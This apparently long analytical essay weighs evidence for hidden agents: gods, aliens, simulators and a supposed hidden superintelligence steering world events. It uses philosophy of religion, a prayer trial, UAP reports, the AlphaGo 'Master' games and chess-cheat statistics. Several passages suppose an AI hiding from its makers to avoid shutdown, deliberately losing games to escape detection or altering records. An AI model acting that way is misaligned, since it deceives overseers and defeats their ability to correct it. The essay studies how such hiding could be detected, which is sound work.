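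Hare's lunatic reasons the same way as someone who takes a computer's blunders as a sign of its cunning, and Hare may be right that evidence won't move such a person. Glenn Bezalel has proposed that we treat conspiracy theories in general as bliks, attitudes that underlie our reasoning. Hesse and Weidemann reject this because it fits badly with our conviction that some of these theories are preposterous. If they were all just bliks, it would be hard to say what is wrong with the bad ones.

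Flew also objects, in *Flew's Response to Hare*, that believers use their statements to support other statements, which a blik can't do. If "my soul must be immortal because God loves his children" means no more than "my soul must be immortal", anyone who takes comfort from it is like someone trying to clear an overdraft with a cheque drawn on the same account. Likewise, "prices fell because a hidden mind wanted them to" adds nothing to "prices fell" unless it explains why they didn't rise.

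Basil Mitchell gave the most useful reply here. In an occupied country, a partisan spends a night talking with a stranger, who says he commands the resistance and asks the partisan to trust him whatever happens. The partisan is completely convinced. Later the Stranger sometimes helps the resistance, and sometimes appears in police uniform, handing its members over to the enemy. The partisan goes on saying "He is on our side." Unlike the lunatic, he admits that the arrests count against this and is troubled by them, but he doesn't treat them as decisive. Mitchell thought nobody could say in advance how long this would remain reasonable. It depends partly on how strong an impression the Stranger made at the start.

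So belief in a hidden agent can survive contrary evidence without being empty, provided the believer had good reason to believe in the first place and gives that evidence some weight. Most people who believe in a hidden superintelligence have had nothing like the partisan's night of conversation with the Stranger. They have inferred its existence from the ambiguous behaviour itself, as if the partisan had never met the Stranger and had deduced that he had a secret ally from seeing a policeman make arrests.

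Flew answered Mitchell that a human Stranger might lack the means to help, but an all-powerful God has no such excuse. A superintelligence is closer to the Stranger, since it has physical limits and might have to let something go wrong to avoid exposure. Defenders of the claim can fairly use that excuse, but they must then stop crediting the superintelligence with feats that such a limited agent couldn't manage.

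### When failing to see a reason is evidence

The philosopher William Rowe described a fawn that is trapped in a forest fire and burned to death. Many people have tried to think of a good that could justify God in allowing such suffering, and have found none. Rowe concluded that there is probably no such good, and therefore no all-powerful and perfectly good God, because such a God would prevent suffering that served no purpose.

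The crucial step is to infer that there is no reason because we can't see one. Perrine, in *Skeptical Theism*, calls this a "noseeum" inference, after a biting insect usually too small to see. Sceptical theists attack this step, and one needn't believe in God to agree with them. Stephen Wykstra proposed in 1984 that not noticing something justifies inferring its absence only if it is reasonable to think we would probably have noticed it if it were there. A doctor who drops a needle, picks it up and declares it free of bacteria after looking at it breaks this rule, because a contaminated needle would look the same.

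Wykstra thinks God's reasons are like bacteria, which we wouldn't see with the naked eye even if they were there. A baby can't evaluate its parents' plans for its life, and he thinks we are at least as poorly placed to evaluate God's. Other sceptical theists make a similar point about sampling. A gardener who has grown only habaneros shouldn't draw conclusions about when all hot peppers flower. Likewise, they argue, we have no good reason to think the goods we know of are representative of all goods, so if we find no justification among them, we can conclude little about the rest.

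Critics can accept Wykstra's condition and still deny that it helps the theist. Kraay (2007), in *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence*, accepts roughly this condition on the inference and defends a premise of Rowe's argument. The two sides then disagree about whether we would expect to see God's reasons for allowing suffering if he had any. Rowe thought that a loving God would at least tell us those reasons or comfort us, rather than stay silent while we suffer. Sceptical theists reply that God may also have a reason for the silence that we can't see.

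Wykstra's condition governs when we may *believe* that something is absent, but a search too poor to justify that belief can still shift the odds a little. Some critics of theism therefore argue that each apparently pointless evil is slight evidence against God, and that this evidence adds up because there are so many such evils. But the cases may not be independent, since God might have one unknown reason for allowing them all.

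Wykstra's condition blocks some quick dismissals of a hidden superintelligence. "I can't see why it would want that election result" is a noseeum inference, and a novice can't explain every move a grandmaster makes either. But we should still count a lack of traces against the claim where we would expect to find them. Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories* describes Keeley's practical way to tell these cases apart. If diligent searches have succeeded in similar cases, their failure in this one should lower our confidence in the conspiracy. Investigators have often traced human hackers through computer logs, so finding nothing in those logs is some evidence against a program that works the way hackers do. Failing to think of a motive is weaker evidence, because nobody has a record of working out a superintelligence's motives.

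### The price of saying that its reasons are beyond us

Erik Wielenberg argued in 2010 that if we can't judge what reasons God has for allowing suffering, we can't judge what reasons God has for lying either. According to *Sceptical theism and a lying God*, this would mean that, for all we know, God's word is "not a divine revelation but a divine lie". That is a problem for most religious sceptical theists, who accept some things only because they think God has said them.

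The worry applies to more than scripture. Jonback, in *Why Skeptical Theists*, discusses Stephen Law's analogy of Olly, who owns a "reality-projector" that produces convincing illusions. If you knew Olly had this machine and couldn't judge whether he had a reason to use it on you, you would be little better off than with Descartes's demon. A God who can do anything could produce the same illusions.

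Sceptical theists have several replies. *Sceptical theism and divine truths* (2011) argues that Wielenberg's reasoning is less plausible than the original case against Rowe's inference, so one can accept that case without accepting Wielenberg's reasoning. Jonback restricts the scepticism by relying on a more specific idea of God and on common sense. In *Some Considerations Concerning CORNEA, Global Skepticism, and Trust*, Boyce argues that we have independent reason to accept some modest principles against general scepticism, and that these are enough to protect Wykstra's version.

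These replies may justify trusting our eyes, but they give much less support for trusting a hidden superintelligence's own word. Suppose a chatbot tells someone that it speaks for a hidden mind that is steering the world toward peace. People who believe that God is truthful can cite a tradition about God's character, but nobody has an independent account of the hidden mind's character. If its purposes really are beyond us, deceiving this person may be one of them. The message would also be unsurprising if there were no hidden mind, since chatbots can produce text about almost anything.

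The philosopher Nevin Climenhaga raises a more general problem for skeptical theists. He argues that if we can't tell how likely the world's evil would be if God existed, then we mostly can't tell how likely God's existence is given that evil, and should be agnostic (abstract reproduced in exapologist, 2022, *Climenhaga's New Paper Raises a Problem for Skeptical Theists*).

Suppose a hidden mind has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, and an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening without it. If we refuse to say how likely the event is with the mind, that figure could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. After the event, the probability that the mind exists could therefore be anything from zero to about 0.5 per cent. After ten independent events like this, it could be anything from zero to about 99.99 per cent. A defender who says that we can't know what the mind would do has protected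 the claim from refutation, but can't call it likely either. The defender can fix this by spreading rough percentages over the mind's possible goals, as with the border quarrel, and then events can count against the claim again.

### Why a loving God would hide

Rowe's argument starts from suffering. John Schellenberg, in his 1993 book *Divine Hiddenness and Human Reason*, started from the hiding itself. His argument goes roughly like this:

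1. A perfectly loving God would always be open to a relationship with anyone who is capable of one and isn't resisting it.
2. Nobody can have a relationship with someone whose existence they don't believe in, so such a God would make sure that these people believed.
3. Some people are capable of the relationship and aren't resisting it, but don't believe.
4. Therefore there is no perfectly loving God.

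The philosopher Michael Murray developed one of the main replies, that God hides to protect our freedom. Drivers slow down when they can see a police car. If God's presence and the threat of punishment were just as obvious, we would behave well out of fear, and our good conduct would no longer reflect our character. Schellenberg answers that plenty of people have been convinced that God exists and sinned anyway, so belief doesn't seem to take away the choice.

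Hiddenness is evidence against Schellenberg's God because love gives that God a reason to be known. It isn't evidence against an agent with no such reason, and a program that expected its discoverers to switch it off would have a strong reason to hide. A similar argument does apply to the claim that a hidden superintelligence is looking after us, but there the evidence is the absence of help, because such a mind could be kind without revealing itself. For example, it could send a laboratory the design for a cheap, lifelong malaria vaccine under the name of a retired chemist. The longer such help fails to arrive, the less likely it is that a mind both able and willing to give it exists.

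### A trial of prayer

Researchers have also tried to test for a hidden agent directly. The largest trial of prayer for the sick, known as STEP, followed 1,802 patients having coronary bypass surgery at six American hospitals. Herbert Benson and colleagues (2006) randomly assigned the patients to three groups. They told two groups that strangers might or might not pray for them, and the strangers prayed for only one of the two. They told the third group, correctly, that strangers would pray for them. The strangers belonged to three Christian groups and received the first name and last initial of each patient they prayed for. Starting the night before the operation, they prayed for two weeks that it would succeed and that the patient would recover quickly without complications.

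| Group | Patients | Complications within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Prayed for, not certain of it | 604 | 52% |
| Not prayed for, not certain of it | 597 | 51% |
| Prayed for, certain of it | 601 | 59% |

The first two rows test whether prayer works when patients don't know about it, and their results are almost the same. With groups of this size, the result is compatible with anything from about 4 percentage points fewer complications to about 7 points more. It is strong evidence against a God who reliably gives such patients a large benefit when strangers ask, but little evidence about a very small benefit. Nearly all the patients also expected friends or relatives to pray for them, so Benson and colleagues tested the effect of adding strangers' prayers.

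The patients who knew that strangers were praying for them did worse than those who were unsure. Chance could explain this, and so could anxiety, if some of them wondered whether the hospital had arranged prayers because they were so ill. Someone could also attribute the result to a spiteful agent, though nobody had predicted one beforehand, and it would have had to spare the patients who were unsure.

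Many believers would not have expected a benefit, because God may decline to take part in experiments. Mitchell quoted the biblical command not to put God to the test. We would expect rows this similar whether God declined to take part or did not exist, so the trial does not change the odds between the two, just as failed searches do not change the odds that a perfect hider exists. But if God did decline, he would have had to withhold help from 1,205 sick people whom others were sincerely praying for, because researchers were measuring the results.

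A program would have to know about a test to avoid it, so investigators can use records that already exist. In 1872, Francis Galton noted that whole nations pray for their monarchs to live long, yet monarchs had lived shorter lives than other well-off people. (Perhaps few of those prayers were heartfelt, and monarchs' lives are unusual in other ways.) An all-knowing God would have foreseen Galton's comparison, but a program that swung council votes in January couldn't easily have foreseen every comparison an auditor would invent in November. It might still be able to alter the records.

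### Superintelligence as a hidden god

Some writers on superintelligence have themselves compared it to God. Cannon (2009), in *Is God a Subtle Singleton?*, starts from Bostrom's idea of a singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker at the top. Bostrom suggested that a superintelligent machine in this position might be almost undetectable in daily life, acting only as "a subtle enforcer of certain background conditions". Elsewhere, he remarked that people running a simulation would be rather like gods to its inhabitants. Cannon combines the two ideas and finds the result similar to some religious views of God.

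The two beings are similar, but that doesn't make either more likely to exist. Bostrom was describing what such a machine *might* do. A machine that only enforced background conditions would do much less than the hidden-superintelligence hypothesis requires. If it prevented a certain kind of weapon from ever working and otherwise left us alone, it wouldn't explain any particular war or election. We might mistake its one rule for a law of nature, and could become suspicious only if our physics implied that the weapon should work.

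On LessWrong, commenters have tried to weigh God like any other hypothesis. One started by giving theism and its rivals equal probabilities. Private experiences of talking with gods counted very slightly in favour of theism, since people easily mislead themselves. Failed attempts at repeatable contact counted slightly against theism as a whole, but strongly against a god who can communicate with us and wants to, and hardly at all against other gods. Evolution likewise counted strongly against gods who had a particular design for human beings in mind. Theism ended up less probable than its rivals, mainly because gods who act in our part of the universe had become much less likely.

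The same sorting weakens the hidden-superintelligence hypothesis. Apart from minds that hide perfectly, tests that find nothing count least against minds that don't affect wars or markets, and those minds aren't steering world events.

Another commenter replied with a "shy god", who retreats as our methods of finding things out improve but still works miracles when nobody is looking closely. Reports of miracles should then become rarer where observation is better, but we would expect the same if there were no miracles and people sometimes made mistakes, because good cameras prevent mistakes. To tell the two apart, we would need a place where observation was good and the god didn't know it. A shy superintelligence would also have fewer ways to act unnoticed with every improvement in logging and auditing, and might eventually have too few to steer world events.

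### Where the comparison breaks down

God and a hidden superintelligence would both be superior to us, purposeful and unseen. The arguments of Flew, Mitchell, Wykstra and Climenhaga depend only on those features, while those of Rowe and Schellenberg also depend on God's goodness. *Is a belief in providence the same as a belief in conspiracy?* notes that people who believe in providence or a secret cabal both suppose that someone is secretly controlling events, but believers in providence think that agent is good. Most people who suspect a hidden superintelligence don't assume it is good, so pointing to the world's misery won't refute them.

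*God as the Ultimate Conspiracy Theory* (2007) uses arguments about secular conspiracies to defend agnosticism about God. Agnosticism may be right for an eternal being outside the world, but it is too cautious for a machine that somebody built, because we can ask when it was built, by whom and with what.

A built machine has a maker, who may have left a record of what it was for. It has a physical and social footprint, from chips to helpers, that it can't easily do without. Flew's believer could simply call the gardener intangible, but a defender of the machine claim can't do the same, because a program has to run on hardware. A machine also has a start date. Theologians can't compare the world with how it was before God, since on most accounts there was no such time, but anyone who thinks a program has been swinging elections since 2024 can look up how earlier elections went and say what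 changed.

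## Hidden aliens and simulators

Besides gods, people have proposed aliens and the operators of a simulation as hidden overseers. Scientists and philosophers have worked out in some detail how either might stay hidden, mostly without claiming that anyone is steering events.

### Wardens and camouflage

Over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked where everybody was. *The Search for Technosignatures* (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026), a review of possible traces of alien technology, uses a calculation to show why the question is awkward. A ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could cross the galaxy in a million years. Earth is 4.5 billion years old, so a long-lived civilisation has had time for 4,500 crossings since our planet formed, yet nobody has found a visitor.

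In 1973 the astronomer John Ball proposed the zoo hypothesis to explain why we have found no aliens. It holds that advanced civilisations know about us and deliberately leave us undisturbed, as wardens leave the animals in a nature reserve. Ball predicted that we will never find them, because they don't want us to and can prevent it. A single deliberate message to Earth would refute the hypothesis. The hypothesis also rules out steering, because a civilisation that swings elections is not leaving us undisturbed. Anyone who cites it to explain why a steering mind stays hidden is therefore relying on a theory that contradicts their claim.

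In *Brane Worlds, the Subanthropic Principle and the Undetectability Conjecture*, the physicist Beatriz Gato-Rivera suggests a different reason for aliens to hide. She conjectures that advanced civilisations generally camouflage their planets because some of their neighbours are aggressive, and that outside observers receive only distorted data. She compares us to mountain gorillas, who don't know that they live in a protected reserve inside a country. She predicts that searches for alien radio signals will probably fail. A civilisation might learn to hide within a few hundred years of its first broadcasts, so another planet's last television programmes could have reached Earth 200,000 years ago. A signal from a young civilisation would therefore fit the conjecture, but finding several advanced civilisations that made no effort to hide would be strong evidence against it.

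The conjecture is compatible with many events but predicts few of them. Gato-Rivera (2005), in *A Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, suggests that our hosts may have discreetly guided our science and society, protected us from large meteorites, and improved the planet by removing unwanted species. All of this is possible, but it could explain an asteroid that misses Earth as easily as the one that killed the dinosaurs, so no asteroid can be evidence for it. She also thinks the absence of any alien attack in recorded history could be a clue that someone is protecting us, but we would see the same absence if nobody were out there.

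Gato-Rivera fairly objects that astronomers assume nobody is tampering with their data and then conclude from the data that nobody is there. But her own argument starts from the great age of other stars, which astronomers measured with the same kinds of instruments. She could reply that aliens disguise only their planets, though that would be a further assumption about what they choose to fake.

### Whether everyone would keep to the policy

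The main objection to the zoo hypothesis is that a single civilisation could end the concealment by revealing itself. If 100 independent civilisations could reach us, and each had a 99 per cent chance of keeping quiet, the chance that all of them would do so is 37 per cent. With 1,000 civilisations, it is about 1 in 23,000.

Defenders answer that the civilisations would not be independent. The mathematician Thomas Hair argued in 2011 that the first civilisation in the galaxy might have been alone for as long as 300 million years, and could then have taught its rules to each newcomer. Forgan (2011), in *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony*, replied that no lesson travels faster than light. One civilisation can shape the next one's customs from the start only if

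(speed of light × time between their appearances)² − (distance between them)² > 0.

If a second civilisation appears 10,000 years after the first and 30,000 light years away, it has 20,000 years to form its own customs before the first one's signals can reach it. Forgan simulated the history of the galaxy 30 times, assuming that complex life is rare. In every run, at least one civilisation arose before its predecessor's signals could arrive.

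That result concerns each civilisation's influence on the next one. A founder that survived could reach the latecomers itself, since a signal crosses the galaxy in about 100,000 years, far less than 300 million. Forgan granted this, but thought such a long-lived founder improbable. Forgan (2016), in *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?*, then counted how many separate groups would form. When civilisations lasted 100,000 years on average and nearly all arose within a few million years of one another, more than a thousand of them settled into about three groups. When their appearances were spread over hundreds of millions of years, nearly every civilisation formed its own group until there were more than 300. A single galactic club required all civilisations to last much longer than a million years and to arise close together in time.

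Forgan also concluded that one ancient civilisation could not unite the rest. But he tested this by letting civilisations' lifetimes vary widely around a short average, which isn't quite the same as having a founding civilisation that never dies out.

The defenders' better answer is that only civilisations that can reach Earth need to agree, not the whole galaxy. Forgan accepts that we may live in a region controlled by one group that avoids contact. Groups with different customs might also negotiate a common policy later, or a strong group might impose one. Forgan's work therefore makes the zoo hypothesis less probable without refuting it. Camouflage needs no treaty, because each civilisation hides for its own safety, but Gato-Rivera's account still requires someone to keep aggressive neighbours away from Earth. Similarly, an alien mind that secretly steers our politics would have to hide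 from us and stop every other visitor from revealing it.

### How much of the Solar System anyone has searched

We can be more exact about aliens who are not trying to hide. In *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System*, Jacob Haqq-Misra and Ravi Kopparapu asked how sure we can be that a given place contains no robotic probes between 1 and 10 metres across.

Suppose that people have examined a share *s* of the place in enough detail to notice such a probe. If one is there, they have missed it with a probability of 1 − *s*. If their images are too coarse to show an object of that size, they were certain to miss it, however much ground the images cover. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu started from even odds that a probe is present, which gives

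chance that the place holds no probe = 1 ÷ (2 − *s*).

Their estimates of *s*, made in 2011, lead to these results:

| Place | Share examined in enough detail | Chance of no probe |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 70 to 100% | 77% or more |
| Moon | at most 50% | at most 67% |
| Mars | at most 10% | at most 53% |
| Asteroid belt, Kuiper belt | at most 0.1% | 50% |

This is a good model for reporting an incomplete search. The two researchers state what they were looking for, how much they think people have examined, and what they believed beforehand, so a reader who disagrees with any of these can change it and recalculate. They also admit that the deep ocean and underground are mostly unexplored, and that a 10-metre satellite and a 10-metre boulder look much alike from orbit.

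Their starting assumption of even odds is the weakest part. The 50 per cent for the asteroid belt is that assumption, which evidence has barely changed. Someone who started with a 1 in 1,000 chance for the Moon would be at about 1 in 2,000 after the same half-complete search. Even odds also can't hold everywhere at once. If Earth, the Moon, Mars and the asteroid belt each independently had a 50 per cent chance of holding a probe, the chance that at least one did would be 94 per cent before anyone had looked.

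Coverage has improved less since then than one might expect. According to Vidal and colleagues, maps of the Moon now show details half a metre across, but the smallest visible details are 100 metres across on the global map of Mars, a kilometre on that of Venus, and about 10 kilometres in the best images of Uranus's moons. Software has picked out the Apollo 15 landing site in the lunar images, which shows that the method can find a real machine, but nobody has yet searched the whole collection systematically.

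Finding smaller probes would require a new search, because even a complete survey for objects a metre wide would not change the odds that probes the size of dust grains exist. Engineers have already designed computers a millimetre across, and *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (2026) proposes searching a cubic metre of lunar soil for artefacts no bigger than dust grains.

Beatriz Villarroel and colleagues found nine points of light on a photograph that Palomar Observatory took on 12 April 1950, seven years before the first artificial satellite. The points do not appear in pictures taken half an hour earlier and six days later. Villarroel's team later reported that such flashes are rarer inside Earth's shadow, as we would expect if they were sunlight reflected from objects in orbit. Other astronomers suspect flaws in the photographic emulsion, and Watters and colleagues disputed the shadow result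 in a 2026 analysis. The question remains open, but even confirmed objects in orbit would not show that anyone was influencing events on Earth.

Gaps in our knowledge of the outer Solar System matter much less for a claim about steering. A probe that only watches could sit in the asteroid belt unnoticed for a very long time, but one that changes the outcome of wars or elections would have to send messages, money or objects to Earth, the place people know best.

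### Unidentified objects in the sky

According to the Department of Defense's *DOD Report Discounts Sightings of Extraterrestrial Technology*, a review of nearly 80 years of US government records found no verifiable evidence that any UFO sighting was extraterrestrial. The review was published in March 2024 by the All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office (AARO), which investigates reports of unidentified anomalous phenomena (UAP), the official term that replaced "UFO". Many people nonetheless think alien visitors have already turned up in military records.

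The latest figures come from AARO's *Fiscal Year 2025 Consolidated Annual Report on Unidentified Anomalous Phenomena*, which came out in July 2026 and covers the year to May 2025. Of 319 new reports, investigators resolved 114, archived 191 because the data were too poor to judge, and found that nine deserved further study by specialists. They also resolved 256 older cases, and all 370 resolved cases had ordinary explanations, such as balloons, birds, drones and satellites, including one rocket launch and one person wearing a jet pack. The office knows of no evidence that the government or any company has ever possessed material from a UAP.

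Some of the open cases are strange. A US Navy unit off Virginia reported roughly 100 objects in the air and two craft on the water. DefenseScoop (2026) singled this out as the most striking item in the report, and AARO is still investigating it. Other witnesses described movements beyond any known technology, but their accounts included no technical data.

The government has also been publishing its UAP files in batches since 8 May 2026. Brown (2026), in *The Pentagon has now released five batches of UAP files*, explains that "unresolved" in these files means only that officials can't determine what someone saw, often for lack of data. The eighth batch, released on 20 November, includes three videos from the Middle East (Anderson, 2026, *Pentagon UAP files part 8*) and an unexplained 2023 radar detection over the western United States (David, 2026, *Unidentified Anomalous Phenomena*).

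A large number of unresolved reports is weak evidence for aliens, because we would expect blurred videos and missing radar data with or without aliens. The 370 reports with ordinary explanations are also weaker evidence against aliens than they look, because investigators resolve the easy cases first and a real alien craft would be among the hardest to resolve. We therefore can't conclude from them that fewer than about 1 in 120 reports could plausibly involve anything exotic, as we could if they were a random sample.

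During the year, AARO's analysts began using software that models how sunlight glints off satellites, and it explained 238 sightings. If alien craft had caused most of those sightings, a better model of satellites would not have accounted for them. Someone who thinks the office is lying will not accept this. Vidal and colleagues point out that military secrecy encourages such suspicions, because outsiders can't check data that the armed forces withhold.

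### Bostrom's three possibilities

The case for simulators depends on counting rather than on sightings. In *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?*, which Bostrom published in 2003, he imagined civilisations with enough computing power to simulate the whole mental history of their ancestors. He assumed that a suitable computer program would be conscious, and argued that at least one of these statements is true:

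1. Almost no civilisation at our level survives long enough to gain that power.
2. Almost none of those that gain it run many such simulations.
3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

Let *p* be the share of civilisations that gain the power, *w* the share of those that use it in this way, and *n* the average number of simulated histories that each of these runs. If a simulated history contains as many people as a real one, then

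share of people who are simulated = *pwn* ÷ (*pwn* + 1).

If *p* and *w* are both 1 per cent and *n* is a million, then *pwn* is 100, and about 99 per cent of people are simulated. For that share to be low, either *p* must be tiny (the first statement) or *w* must be tiny (the second). Bostrom thought it sensible to divide our confidence roughly evenly among the three statements, and did not claim that we live in a simulation.

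None of this gives a reason to expect the simulators to intervene, because the formula counts simulated people whether or not anyone interferes with them. Suppose someone gives the third statement a probability of 1 in 3 and thinks that 1 in 100 simulators meddles in public events. The chance that we live in a simulation whose creators meddle is then 1 in 300, but the argument supplies only the 1 in 3. Simulators who wanted to study their real ancestors would have a reason to leave the program alone. Others might run thousands of copies and change something in each to see what happened. We have no way to tell which kind is more common.

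Bostrom wrote that ordinary study of our world is the best guide to how simulators have arranged it. If wars have so far followed from quarrels over land and power, someone who becomes convinced of the third statement should expect the next war to do the same. Simulators who chose the starting conditions and then let the program run would, in a sense, have caused everything, but they would not be steering events.

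### Looking for the grid

Silas Beane, Zohreh Davoudi and Martin Savage proposed a physical test in *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation* (2012). Physicists who simulate the particles inside an atomic nucleus divide space and time into a grid of points. Beane and colleagues asked what we would see if somebody had simulated our whole universe on such a grid.

A grid limits how much energy a particle can have, and a finer grid allows more. Astronomers have observed cosmic rays (fast particles from space) with so much energy that the grid points would have to be no more than about 2 × 10⁻²⁷ metres apart, roughly a trillionth of the width of a proton. A cubic grid also isn't the same in every direction, so the most energetic cosmic rays might behave differently along its axes than along its diagonals.

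The test assumes that the simulators use a method like ours, with a regular grid coarse enough to affect particles we can observe. If astronomers find no preferred directions, they will have evidence against that design but not against a finer grid or some other method. If they do find them, the explanation might be that space itself is grainy, without anyone having programmed it. The test also assumes that the simulators aren't hiding flaws. Bostrom had already noted that they could edit the memory of anyone who noticed a flaw, or rewind the program and run it again, in which case no experiment would reveal them.

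In *Astrophysical Constraints on the Simulation Hypothesis for This Universe* (2025), the astrophysicist Franco Vazza used the physical link between information and energy to estimate how much energy a simulation would need. He considered simulations of the whole visible universe, Earth alone, and a coarse version of Earth that would still agree with our observations of high-energy neutrinos. He found all three impossible for simulators whose universe has the same physics as ours.

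Vazza accepts that a universe with very different physics might be able to simulate ours, but his result would still seriously weaken Bostrom's argument, because Bostrom used known physics to estimate what future civilisations could run. They disagree about how much a simulator must compute. Bostrom supposed that it needs to compute people's brains and only as much of their surroundings as they notice, filling in microscopic details when someone looks through a microscope. On his figures, a computer with the mass of a planet could then simulate all of human mental history by using a millionth of its capacity for one second. Vazza's totals are decisive only if such shortcuts would fail, and nobody has shown how little detail would be enough to fool every physicist.

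### The cosmic host

In 2024 Bostrom widened the group of possible overseers. He argues in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* that humanity probably lives within a "cosmic host" of powerful beings, who might be alien civilisations, simulators or gods. He suggests that the host may support norms that we have moral and practical reasons to respect. It may also want us to build a superintelligence that respects them, and may care more that we do this safely than that we do it soon. Cannon (2024), a religious writer sympathetic to the paper, reproduces these conclusions in *God the Cosmic Host, and AI Creation* with the word "God" in place of "cosmic host".

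Bostrom rates only the first conclusion, that a host exists, as probable. He can do so because the category is broad enough to include a civilisation in a galaxy we will never see, which has no influence on Earth. He also allows that the host may be unable to control some regions, or may choose not to. Someone who accepts that a host probably exists has therefore accepted very little about whether anyone is steering events on Earth.

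One suggestion does come close to steering. As Cannon summarises it, the host might oppose us if we seemed likely to build a superintelligence that violated its norms. This could become testable if someone described what the opposition would look like. Without that description, the suggestion fits a completed data centre as well as a cancelled one, because completion could be taken as a sign of the host's approval.

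### How these agents compare with a machine people built

| | Built or escaped machine | Aliens | Simulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for the prior | Costs of chips and power, and the known laboratories' lead | Ages of stars and travel times, but one known case of intelligence | A count of simulations that nobody has observed |
| Known aims | Its makers' instructions, or its need for hardware | Guesses from human wardens and armies | Almost none |
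| Required footprint | Chips, electricity and money on Earth | Equipment somewhere, and some channel to Earth | Nothing inside our world |
| Can a search be finished? | Yes, for a fixed list of sites | Only for a given place and size of object | No |

As people learn more about chips and laboratories, they can better estimate the prior probability that someone has built a hidden superintelligence. Astronomers may learn how often planets develop life, but they would still not know how often life produces travellers who hide. We would not be able to find out how many simulations others have run by measuring anything inside our world.

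The largest gap in explaining a particular event by hidden aliens or simulators is that we don't know their aims. Ball and Gato-Rivera had to infer aliens' aims from how people use nature reserves and camouflage, and a simulator's purposes could be anything from research to entertainment.

We can finish a search only if the hidden agent needs something we can list. Inspectors could visit every large data centre on Earth, although they would have to check many at once in case a program moved. A survey of the Moon can cover every object a metre wide, but looking for objects the size of dust would require a new survey. No search will reduce the remaining probability of simulators or of a perfect hider.

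## Signs that have been proposed, and what each would show

In 2025, a LessWrong poster asked whether companies might be secretly testing superhuman agents online and listed several places to look: anonymous trading accounts that beat the market for longer than luck or inside knowledge could explain, new game accounts that nobody can defeat, code repositories that a single tireless user fills with flawless work, and social media accounts that hold people's attention without posting like a bot. A commenter objected that an agent trying to hide would be unlikely to reveal itself by winning games or writing impressive code.

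An unbeatable Go account appearing online would be weak evidence of a hidden superintelligence. A company testing a program wants to see it win, but a hidden superintelligence would gain little from winning at Go. Suppose that laboratories and hobbyists put such an account online in 5 per cent of years, and that a hidden superintelligence, if one exists, would do so in another 1 per cent. The chance of seeing such an account in a given year is then 5 per cent without the superintelligence and about 6 per cent with it, a likelihood ratio of only 1.2.

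The objection is weaker for the other places on the list. A superintelligence steering world events can avoid board games, but it probably needs money and may need to persuade people, so it has a reason to trade and argue. But the methods for spotting a machine work best in games.

### Sixty games of Go

On 29 December 2016, an unknown player called Magister, soon renamed Master, appeared on a Korean Go server. It later moved to a Chinese server. On most days it played about ten games, many against the best professionals in the world. According to Quartz's *Google’s AlphaGo AI secretively won more than 50 straight games*, it had won 60 games and lost none by 4 January. The server recorded one game as a tie because the opponent's connection had failed. Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, lost to it three times.

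Master hardly rested between games, and it played at an unnaturally even pace. Yu Bin, the Chinese national team's coach, argued that only a robot could make a move almost every five seconds. The results were stronger evidence, and *Mysterious Tygem user Master(P) turns out to be AlphaGo* (Bambusch, 2017) describes how suspicion grew with each win. If the best human alive had an 80 per cent chance of beating each of these opponents, which is generous for the games against Ke Jie, the chance of winning 60 in a row would be 0.8⁶⁰, or about 1 in 650,000.

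While the games were still going on, Dou (2017), in *Is AlphaGo the Master?*, reported that almost everyone agreed Master was an AI. People disagreed about whose it was. Many thought it was AlphaGo, but Scientific American's *Secret Test of Google AI Bot Stops Top Go Players* notes that others suspected a rival team, because Chinese and South Korean scientists had said they were working on Go programs. The question was settled only when someone using the account wrote that he was Aja Huang, a member of the AlphaGo team, and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, confirmed it. American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo confirmed as Master/Magister* (2017) quotes Hassabis as saying the team had wanted "to check that it's working as well as we hoped".

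The players correctly concluded that they were playing a machine, but they had two advantages that someone looking for a hidden superintelligence lacks. They already knew that such programs existed, because AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, nine months earlier. DeepMind also let Master play at full strength. If Master had deliberately lost one game in four and stopped playing in the evenings, its 45 wins out of 60 would have been an ordinary result for the imaginary human with an 80 per cent chance of winning each game.

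### How to catch a chess player using an engine

Chess cheats try to hide that they are consulting an engine, a program that calculates the best moves. In the Los Angeles Times article *A top expert on chess cheating explains how AI has transformed human* (2022), computer scientist Kenneth Regan says ordinary software on a phone can "destroy any human player on the planet". Investigators therefore have a standard of play that no unaided human reaches, and they can run the same engines to see which moves a cheat would have been given.

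Strong players often find the engine's move by themselves, so the investigator has to know how often to expect a match. Regan (2025), in *Prof. Regan’s statistical system explained*, gives the expected rates for players with different ratings, which measure past results. A player rated 1400 should match the engine on 39 per cent of moves, a strong amateur rated 2100 on about 50 per cent, and a player rated 2800, the level of the world's best, on 61 per cent.

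The investigator then measures how far the player's result is from the expected one. If *r* is the probability that an honest player of this rating finds the engine's move in a given position, then

z = (observed matches − expected matches) ÷ √(sum of *r*(1 − *r*) over all positions).

The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance departure from the expected number. Suppose our 2100-rated player makes 100 moves, usually about four games, and matches the engine on 70 of them. If *r* is 0.5 in every position, the expected number is 50, the standard deviation is √25, or 5, and z = (70 − 50) ÷ 5 = 4. An honest player would score that high about once in 31,574 attempts.

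This doesn't mean that the player is 31,573 times more likely to be cheating than not. Regan (2022), in *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*, multiplies by the odds before the test. He puts the rate of cheating at somewhere between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 10,000 when people play in the same room, and between 1 in 50 and 1 in 100 online. With the lower rate in each case, the odds come out like this:

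| z | Honest players who score this high | Odds of cheating, in person | Odds of cheating, online |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 1 to 227 | 1 to 2.3 |
| 3 | 1 in 741 | 1 to 13 | 7 to 1 |
| 4 | 1 in 31,574 | 3 to 1 | 316 to 1 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 349 to 1 | 35,000 to 1 |

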